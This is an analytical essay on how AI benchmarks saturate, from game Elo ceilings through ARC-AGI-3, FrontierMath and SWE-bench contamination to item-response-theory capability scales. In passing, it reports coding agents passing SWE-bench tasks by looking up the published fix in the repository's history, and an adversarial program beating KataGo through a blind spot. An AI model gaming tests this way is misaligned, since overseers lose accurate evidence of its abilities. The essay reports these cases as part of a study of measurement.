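Real chess programs followed a similar line, with the best ratings rising by very roughly 50 points a year from the mid-1980s to the 2010s. At that rate, the newest program's odds of beating any fixed older one double about every two and a half years. Computers became exponentially faster over the same period, so these steady gains relied on steeply rising computing power.

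### Checkers and perfect play

A game runs out as a benchmark most simply when someone solves it. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team at the University of Alberta began work on a checkers program, Chinook, in 1989. In 1992 it lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who won four games to Chinook's two, with 33 draws. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, and Chinook took the title.

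In 2007 the team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The team first worked backwards from the end of the game and computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. It then searched forwards from the start until it reached those positions. The forward search could skip most of the game because, to prove that a player can get at least a draw, it needed only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

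A program that follows the checkers proof never loses, so no opponent can score more than 50% against it. How far its rating can rise above its opponents' depends on how often they make mistakes. If a perfect player would score 55% against the best existing program, that program is only 35 rating points below perfection, and more computing power cannot widen the gap. Programs that never lose can still compete, because the proof guarantees only a draw and one program may be better than another at tempting weaker players into mistakes.

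Researchers have solved several other games. Two researchers independently showed in 1988 that the first player can always win at Connect Four, and Ralph Gasser showed in 1993 that nine men's morris is a draw. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported a computer proof that Othello is also a draw.

### Chess and the problem of draws

Chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, too many for the kind of proof used for checkers. Programs therefore had to evaluate positions they could not search to the end of the game. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½ to 2½ in May 1997.

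Nobody has solved chess, but frequent draws already limit the rating gaps between the top programs. If 90% of games between two programs are draws and the stronger one wins all the rest, it scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. At 98% draws, the largest possible lead is 7 points.

In 2018 DeepMind published the results of 1,000 games between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. AlphaZero was clearly stronger, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Its score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points, whereas counting only the 161 decisive games gives a lead of about 565. A better program that won the same 155 games and drew all the others would have gained only two more Elo points.

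Organisers of engine tournaments respond by choosing the first moves. They pick openings that favour one side, and each pair of programs plays every opening twice, swapping colours. A useful opening leaves White close to the border between a draw and a win, so the stronger program may win with White and draw with Black, scoring 1½ to ½. If the advantage is too large, White wins both games and the programs tie, just as they would after two draws. Unbalanced openings also change the measurement, since the same two programs can be further apart in Elo than they would be from the normal starting position.

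Chess engines stopped being compared with people well before draws became the main difficulty. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2, and world champions have seldom tried a serious match on even terms since. The best engines now have ratings above 3,600 on some computer lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The gap between these ratings isn't a reliable guide to how Carlsen would score against an engine, though the Elo formula gives about 1.5%. Elo ratings have meaning only within a group of players who play one another, and engines and grandmasters have hardly met in serious games for twenty years.

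### Go, handicaps and opponents that break the scale

Go was the obvious next test because the methods that had worked in chess worked poorly in Go. A player has around 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, and programmers had never found a good rule for judging who was ahead in the middle of a game. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1.

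AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, so the results were almost useless for measuring how much stronger it was. Its developers then gave the opponents a handicap of four free stones at the start. These games were more informative, because AlphaGo still won 99% of them against Pachi but only 86% against Zen and 77% against Crazy Stone.

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, the first version to learn entirely from self-play, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A score of 100% implies no upper limit on the Elo gap, because its odds are infinite. By then AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, 3–0, and DeepMind had retired it from competition. Programs could still gain hundreds of Elo points against each other, but their results against people would have looked the same.

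Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so a player who beats the champion should beat everyone the champion beats. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their final version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it. It won by steering KataGo into a rare kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's superhuman rating was accurate for its usual opponents but badly wrong for this one. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

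### Fifty-seven Atari games

Chess and Go programs each mastered one game with known rules. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which let researchers test whether one learning method could master many old Atari games, 57 in the best-known version. Developers still train the method on each game separately, and most of the well-known programs take the screen image and the score as input.

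Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

100% × (program − random) / (human − random)

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human player gets 100%. The human was a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game. This is a far lower standard than the records set by enthusiasts.

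Researchers then usually average the 57 results, and Our World in Data's *Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games* plots this average. It can exceed 100%, but a few games can dominate it. In Video Pinball, random play earns about 16,300 points and the tester earned about 17,700. The denominator is therefore only about 1,400 points, while a good program can score nearly a million. Agent57, which DeepMind presented in March 2020, scored about 69,000% on this game. Its average over all 57 games was about 4,800%, and roughly a quarter of that came from Video Pinball.

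The average can also hide complete failure. DeepMind's MuZero, published a few months earlier, averaged around 5,000%, higher than Agent57, but it did worse than the tester on six games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several traps before earning any points. GDI-H3, the last record holder on the Our World in Data chart, roughly doubled Agent57's average to about 9,600%, but its median was lower, at about 1,150% compared with 1,900%.

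Agent57 was the first program to beat the tester on all 57 games. It learned a range of styles, from cautious play for points to wide exploration with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. A separate component learned when to use each style. Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 beat the tester, after about 78 billion frames of training, or some 40 years of continuous play.

Once a program had won all 57 comparisons, that count could not go any higher, and much of the interest moved to how much practice programs needed. A variant called Atari 100k uses 26 of the games and limits each program to about two hours of play per game, similar to what the tester had. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero reached a median score of 109% under this limit.

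### Poker, armies and alliances

In all of these board games, both players can see the whole position. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good player has to bluff and vary the bluffs so that opponents can't predict them. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta came so close to perfect play in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes that a lifetime of hands would not reveal the difference. In January 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker without fixed bet sizes. In 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at poker without fixed bet sizes while playing against five of them at a time.

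Poker is scored in chips, and Libratus won 14.7 times the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. This score isn't capped at 100%, but large winnings partly reflect the opponents' mistakes, because a perfect player of the two-player game can only break even, on average, against another perfect player.

StarCraft II added a mostly hidden map, thousands of actions per game and real-time play. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Because StarCraft strategies can form a cycle in which each one beats the next, DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league of opponents, some of them included only to find its weaknesses.

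Dota 2 added teamwork between five players. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against volunteers, which implies a lead of about 890 Elo points over the average challenger. These games used only 17 of the more than 100 playable characters.

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time, so a program has to persuade people and judge their promises. Self-play alone can't teach it how people talk. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice its opponents' average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It played well but did not surpass the best humans, so comparison with people could still measure progress when attention moved to general language models.

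### Games as tests of general models

The programs that beat Kasparov and Lee could each play only one game. Language models weren't built to play chess, so their results at it are better evidence about general ability. A game that specialised programs mastered long ago can also be hard again for language models.

Google launched Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025, starting with chess. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. For the ranking, each pair of models played more than 40 games from text alone, without tools or any check on whether their moves were legal. Google had planned more than a hundred games per pair, according to its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. With 40 games and no draws, chance alone can make two equal models appear about 110 Elo points apart, although their games against other models reduce this error.

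In early 2026 the arena added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk to find the hidden traitors among them. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* describes Werewolf as a test of communication and detecting deception, and poker as a test of handling risk. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top two places in all the rankings. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that these models could spot when a Werewolf player's votes contradicted their claims.

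An announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* calls the arena an "evergreen" benchmark, since the opponents improve along with the models. That avoids the ceiling on a win rate, but if every model improves by 100 points, the table looks the same as before. To show progress over time, the organisers have to keep older models or fixed programs in the pool.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes puzzle tests for AI, invented new games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, 110 of which are private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, not even the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

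Most game tests count wins, but this one counts actions. If a strong human tester needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a model at five times the human count, where it would score 4%. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The maximum total is therefore 100%, even for a model that plays far more efficiently than people.

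ARC Prize (2026) announced the test on 25 March with a score of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human figure means that people could finish every game, whereas the AI figure is the efficiency score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human score, but a figure well below 100% is likely under the scoring rule, because many testers did not finish and the baseline comes from the better ones.

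Scores then rose extraordinarily fast:

| When | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In July OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest part of a long game from what the model could see, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

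ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the newer model's scores with both the standard harness and the provider's, and defends the standard harness as an equal test for every developer. Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on which harness one accepts. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which left plenty of room for improvement. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, so later models could gain almost nothing.

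In one set of runs with that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A successor that halved the number again would still score 100%. Even if the score were uncapped, the number of actions could not fall below the shortest possible solution, the equivalent of perfect play in checkers.

ARC Prize found that models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have worked it out, to play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected them to need many more actions than people even on games they could finish. This pattern of play may partly explain why the scores jumped, since a model that starts to understand a game can go directly from near zero to near full marks on it.

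Some high scores mean much less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% from July, but that score was on the public games, and the foundation had already released software that scored 100% on them by replaying human moves. A harness built for particular games also may not help on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

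The research group Epoch AI tested whether models get better with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part of the game it used has 21 objectives to find, and an expert had achieved 20 of them. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. The models took on too much fatigue, which uses up the player's cards. Two of them took on 2.1 cards of fatigue per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and 0.6 for the expert. The models also seldom tried new decks.

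That finding lasted a few months. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, records that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card. The best human player had used the tactic too, and Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* accepts that it was legitimate, but argues that the game tests learning better without the card. When Epoch AI reran several other strong models under the ban, their scores hardly changed. The ban works like an imposed chess opening, except that it was a response to one model's success.

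Frontier models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed Epoch AI's study, on average, and occasionally match the best of them. To measure learning separately from skill, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

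Many **commercial video games** have difficulty settings, which can replace a ladder of opponents. In the card game Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower through a series of fights. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that they win at most 20% at the hardest setting. If a model won 90% of runs at one setting and 20% at the other, the Elo formula would put the difference in difficulty at about 620 points. Models have little room left to improve at the basic setting, but the hardest can still show large gains.

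OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished Pokémon FireRed using only the screen image. On 21 September, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a hard dungeon game in which death is permanent. Kenny, who set up the attempt, believes it is the first recorded win by a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). Astra wrote its own harness and could consult the game's source code. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. This shows that a model can win, but one win in three attempts is compatible with a long-run win rate anywhere from about 1% to more than 80%.

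## Which tests took over, and how long did they last?

In April 2018, language researchers released GLUE, a set of nine English reading tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. The best system at launch averaged about 70 across the nine tasks, and people averaged 87.1. By June 2019, the model XLNet had reached 88.4. A replacement, SuperGLUE, had come out a month earlier. It kept two of the old tasks and added six harder ones, and models took 20 months to pass its human baseline of 89.8.

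Developers usually trained a model on examples of each GLUE task before testing it on that task. Larger language models could answer many kinds of questions without such training, so the next tests looked more like school exams. MMLU, released in September 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Guessing would earn 25%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4, and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee puts the ceiling near 93%. Developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

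Researchers are still finding these errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found wrong answer keys for only 1.2% of the questions, but, as in most such audits, they checked just the disputed ones.

The table covers nine well-known tests. A test "ends" here when the top models score close together near its maximum or when a prominent user drops it, so some dates could reasonably be a few months earlier or later. The successor is the test that took over its role, and it often has different makers.

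| Test | Launched | Best score at launch | Ended | Best score then | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | June 2019 | 88.4 | SuperGLUE |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | January 2021 | 90.3 | MMLU |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | mid-2024 | 88.7% | MMLU-Pro |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | late 2024 | about 96% | FrontierMath |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | early 2026 | about 94% | Humanity's Last Exam |
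| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | February 2026 | 80.9% | SWE-bench Pro |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% | October 2026 | 65.0% | HLE-Diamond |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | September 2026 | 97.6% | FrontierMath Erdős |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | about May 2026 | 80.3% | FrontierCode and others |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but now considers it clearly saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for six recent models from three developers, all between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions.

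Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. But the best score in OpenAI's September table was 65%, from a model with access to tools, so the exam still had room to separate models. Its makers decided to refine it, probably more because of the faulty questions that Zhai and colleagues had documented than because of saturation.

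### Mathematics

The first widely used mathematics tests for language models, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), date from 2021. By 2024 the best models were close to the ceiling on both. GSM8K has more than 1,300 test questions, and about 21 of the 50 that an error-finding method ranked as most suspicious were invalid. Stanford HAI lists the resulting 42% as GSM8K's "invalid question rate", but its own chart labels the figure as precision among those 50 questions, so it does not describe the whole test.

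Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test that would last longer. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The first 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to early doctoral research. When models began to solve more of these, Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems. Most of the contributors to this tier were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into an answer that a program could check. Epoch AI's website suggested that AI might not solve some of the fourth-tier problems for decades.

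Reports usually give the best score at FrontierMath Tier 4's launch as about 5%, but Manifold's prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* records 6.25% on the day of the announcement, or three of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%.

By then it was becoming clear that many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI had once estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In January 2026 it repaired two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty statement and one with a faulty grading program, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began a full review in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. In May,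 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the end, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. If no model could have passed any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about three-fifths of that. The real maximum was probably somewhat higher, since a model can still give the expected answer to a flawed problem.

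The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could do. Epoch AI had pooled many runs of many models and found that 57% of FrontierMath's problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that rerunning the same models indefinitely would solve less than 70%. The review later left 58% of the problems unchanged. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the benchmark's wrong answers, as well as its hard mathematics, limited how many problems the models were credited with solving.

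On the repaired Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems; the tier's other two problems are public. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

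Contamination probably didn't drive GPT-5.4 Pro's record on FrontierMath, even though OpenAI funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Leaked solutions would have produced the opposite pattern.

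Two newer tests take different precautions against leaks. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, so there were no solutions to leak when the test began. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two and that four other models solved none. Larger budgets and repeated attempts brought Astra's total to five, but those attempts don't count towards its score. As people publish solutions, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

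The other test, First Proof, gives systems ten new research problems at a time. Each already has a human solution of at most 12 pages. These solutions could leak, but the organisers published October's only after testing had ended. Experts grade the models' proofs. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system in October solved nine of the ten, two more than in the previous batch. A model can score near the top of this test and near the bottom of FrontierMath Erdős, so tests labelled "research mathematics" can differ widely in difficulty. First Proof's graders also judge writing and citations. They found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, so a system with ten correct proofs could still improve.

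### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

Software made a different kind of test possible, because a program can be run to see whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bugs that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and programmers later fixed. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. The repaired code must then pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. The old code fails the first set and the programmer's fix passes it, while the second set checks that everything else still works.

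SWE-bench's tests came from the programmers' own fixes, and many rejected valid solutions that took a different approach. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose quickly at first. But in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

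To find out, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

- In 49, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
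- Seven had other faults.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. o3 consistently solved the 362 tasks outside the audit, so their tests must be passable and they barely affect this estimate. The best score of 80.9% was therefore about 97% of the apparent maximum.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the record score had risen in six months. One of them, which involves the software Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

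OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of another fix given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks or fixes in training. We don't know from this how much it raised their scores, since a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

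OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had some incentive to do so, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. Still, much of the evidence of contamination came from OpenAI's own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

### How scores passed the ceiling

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more varied tasks, 731 of them public. OpenAI's contamination check found milder contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI recommended the test but soon withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

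A model can score above 70% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks because "broken" doesn't always mean "impossible". Some of these tasks have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete repair passes.

OpenAI's figures make it possible to work out whether lenient tests are enough to explain the excess. A program flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task. Converting the percentages to tasks gives:

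| | Agents and researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| Tasks the best model passed | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks it must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks broken mainly by lenient tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks it must have passed | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Lenient tests therefore explain roughly half to two-thirds of the minimum excess. The best model must also have passed at least 26 tasks whose main fault was an overly strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description. A model can sometimes guess an unstated name from the conventions in the surrounding code, which is a real programming skill. It can also remember the published fix or look it up. In 2025, researchers found agents on SWE-bench Verified looking up the fix in the project's stored history, which still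 contained later changes.

The minimum is based on the assumption that the model passed every sound task. If it failed any of those, it must have passed more broken ones. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the program hadn't flagged, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

Testing models on new items is a more direct way to look for contamination. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. When OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, Astra's score dropped to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, which could explain some of the decline, so the drops alone don't measure contamination. Still, Astra's perfect score on the old items was a poor predictor of its performance on the new ones.

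### What the replacements changed

The simplest replacement keeps the task and makes the items harder, as SuperGLUE, MMLU-Pro and Tier 4 do. Such tests are easy to explain and to compare with their predecessors, but they saturate in the same way.

Others keep the questions and correct the answers, which can raise scores even when the models haven't changed. These corrections tend to come late because a question with a wrong answer in the key looks just like a hard one while every model fails it. Both Epoch AI and OpenAI relied on strong models to find suspicious questions.

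On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, announced the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The new version replaces Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers, split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on HLE-Diamond with 68%. The company also updated its own test of factual knowledge, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, rewriting ambiguous ones and adding new ones.

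Removing easy questions can exaggerate how much harder a test has become. CritPt, a test of research-level physics, had 70 questions in its second version. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. Astra gets 72% on the other 40. If it still solved the 30 easy ones every time, it would score 84% on the full set. Dropping them would then increase its distance from a perfect score from 16 points to 28, with the same 11 or so questions unsolved. The gaps between strong models grow by the same factor, without any new evidence about which is better.

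Tests in new domains do add evidence. The revised index includes Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out 70 scientific research tasks at a computer's command line. This test may not last long either, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and Astra 64.6% in OpenAI's September table. With only 70 tasks, small differences in score could easily be luck, including Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in the index, 63% to 59%.

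A test can also measure a different aspect of familiar work. FrontierCode 2.0, another addition, has 132 programming tasks, with grading meant to reflect whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. A model that passes the functional tests can still score zero if it fails any other essential check. The best model scores 46%. Other tests measure how long a task a model can finish.

Epoch AI similarly suggests dropping any one feature of the classic benchmark, which it describes as text-only, easy to grade, quick to do, and done better by experts than by models. A new test could use images, for instance, or have experts grade the answers, though both would take more time and money.

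Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam among its "legacy" tests. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new index by weight, which should slow contamination. The change of tests also widened the leader's advantage over the best model whose weights are, or soon will be, downloadable, from 3 points to 12. The older tests may have understated the gap, or the new selection may suit the leaders better. The published totals can't separate these explanations.

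### Are lifespans getting shorter?

Stanford HAI writes that tests intended to be challenging for years now saturate in months. The table of nine tests only partly supports this, because lifespans shortened after 2021 but were already short in 2018. GLUE lasted 14 months, MMLU and MATH lasted nearly four years each, and FrontierMath Tier 4 also lasted 14 months.

Other charts depend heavily on which tests they include. Live in the Future, a website, lists six benchmarks with lifespans that fall from about eight years for ImageNet to a year and a half for SWE-bench Verified. Lifespans do not decline across the four tests in between. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, lasted about two years, and three tests that the site dates to 2021 lasted two to three years.

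Any list of saturated tests can show a steep decline in lifespans even if lifespans haven't changed, because it leaves out tests still in use. A benchmark released in 2024 can appear on the list in 2026 only if it saturated within two years. Suppose lifespans are always equally likely to be any whole number of years from one to eight. At the end of 2026, the list would include all the benchmarks from the end of 2018, with an average lifespan of 4.5 years. Listed benchmarks from the end of 2022 would average 2.5 years, and those from the end of 2024 would average 1.5, because the longer-lived ones would still be in use.

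Charts of AI progress also overrepresent famous tests, because people chart the ones that developers report, which are a tiny part of the whole. Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, as did the top 5% of vision datasets. Only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks in their study had a record that improved often enough, over at least a year, for the team to classify its curve. In the largest group of score histories, 460 of 1,079, scores were still improving steadily.

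That study is the broadest available, but it can't show whether lifespans have shortened. Its data end in 2022, before most of the tests in the table existed. It includes only benchmarks with at least a year of records, so it leaves out any that saturated within months, which are the ones most relevant to this question. Because the team scaled each curve to its own last score, a test that stalled at 60% looks the same as one that reached 99%.

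We also don't know which way fame biases the result. Developers may saturate a famous test sooner because they work harder on it. Akhtar and colleagues found that popularity matters little, but this doesn't settle the question because most of their benchmarks were famous enough to appear in several major developers' reports.

A better method would take every benchmark released in a given year, including those still in use, and count how many saturated within, say, two years. Until someone does that for recent tests, the best evidence comes from pairs of tests with similar tasks and similar starting scores. MATH and FrontierMath Tier 4 both had starting scores below 7%, and both are graded only on the final answer. Models took about 45 months to reach 96% on MATH but 14 months to reach 97.6% on Tier 4, although its problems were much harder. The repairs to Tier 4 explain some of that speed,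 but they can't explain the rise from three solved problems to 40, because more than half of the problems needed no repair.

Scores also rose faster on SWE-bench Pro than on the older SWE-bench Verified. Verified went from 33.2% to 80.9% in 18 months, and Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight. In log-odds, scores on Pro rose nearly three times as fast per month. This comparison is weaker than the one in mathematics, because lenient grading and memorized fixes inflated scores on both tests by unknown amounts. Humanity's Last Exam is a partial counterexample. Scores on it started at 13.4% and had reached only 65% after about 20 months, partly because of its faulty questions.

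## Is there a measure that does not run out?

Any score with a maximum eventually stops separating the best models, so some researchers have built scales with no maximum. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single rating, and can add harder tests as the old ones saturate. METR, a research non-profit, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how many hours the tasks take a person.

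### One scale from many tests

Ho and colleagues point out that models now go from the lowest scores on a test to the highest so quickly that no single test covers many years of progress.

Their solution comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question, so a model's expected score is

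score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

As before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Going from 10% to 90% takes a capability gain of 4.4 units at a slope of 1, but only 0.9 units at a slope of 5. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of similar capability well, but it saturates soon after they begin to pass it.

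A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The method can use existing scores, so it doesn't require new tests. Epoch AI publishes its ongoing version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose an older model took only an easy test, a newer model took only a hard one, and a third model took both:

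| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | |
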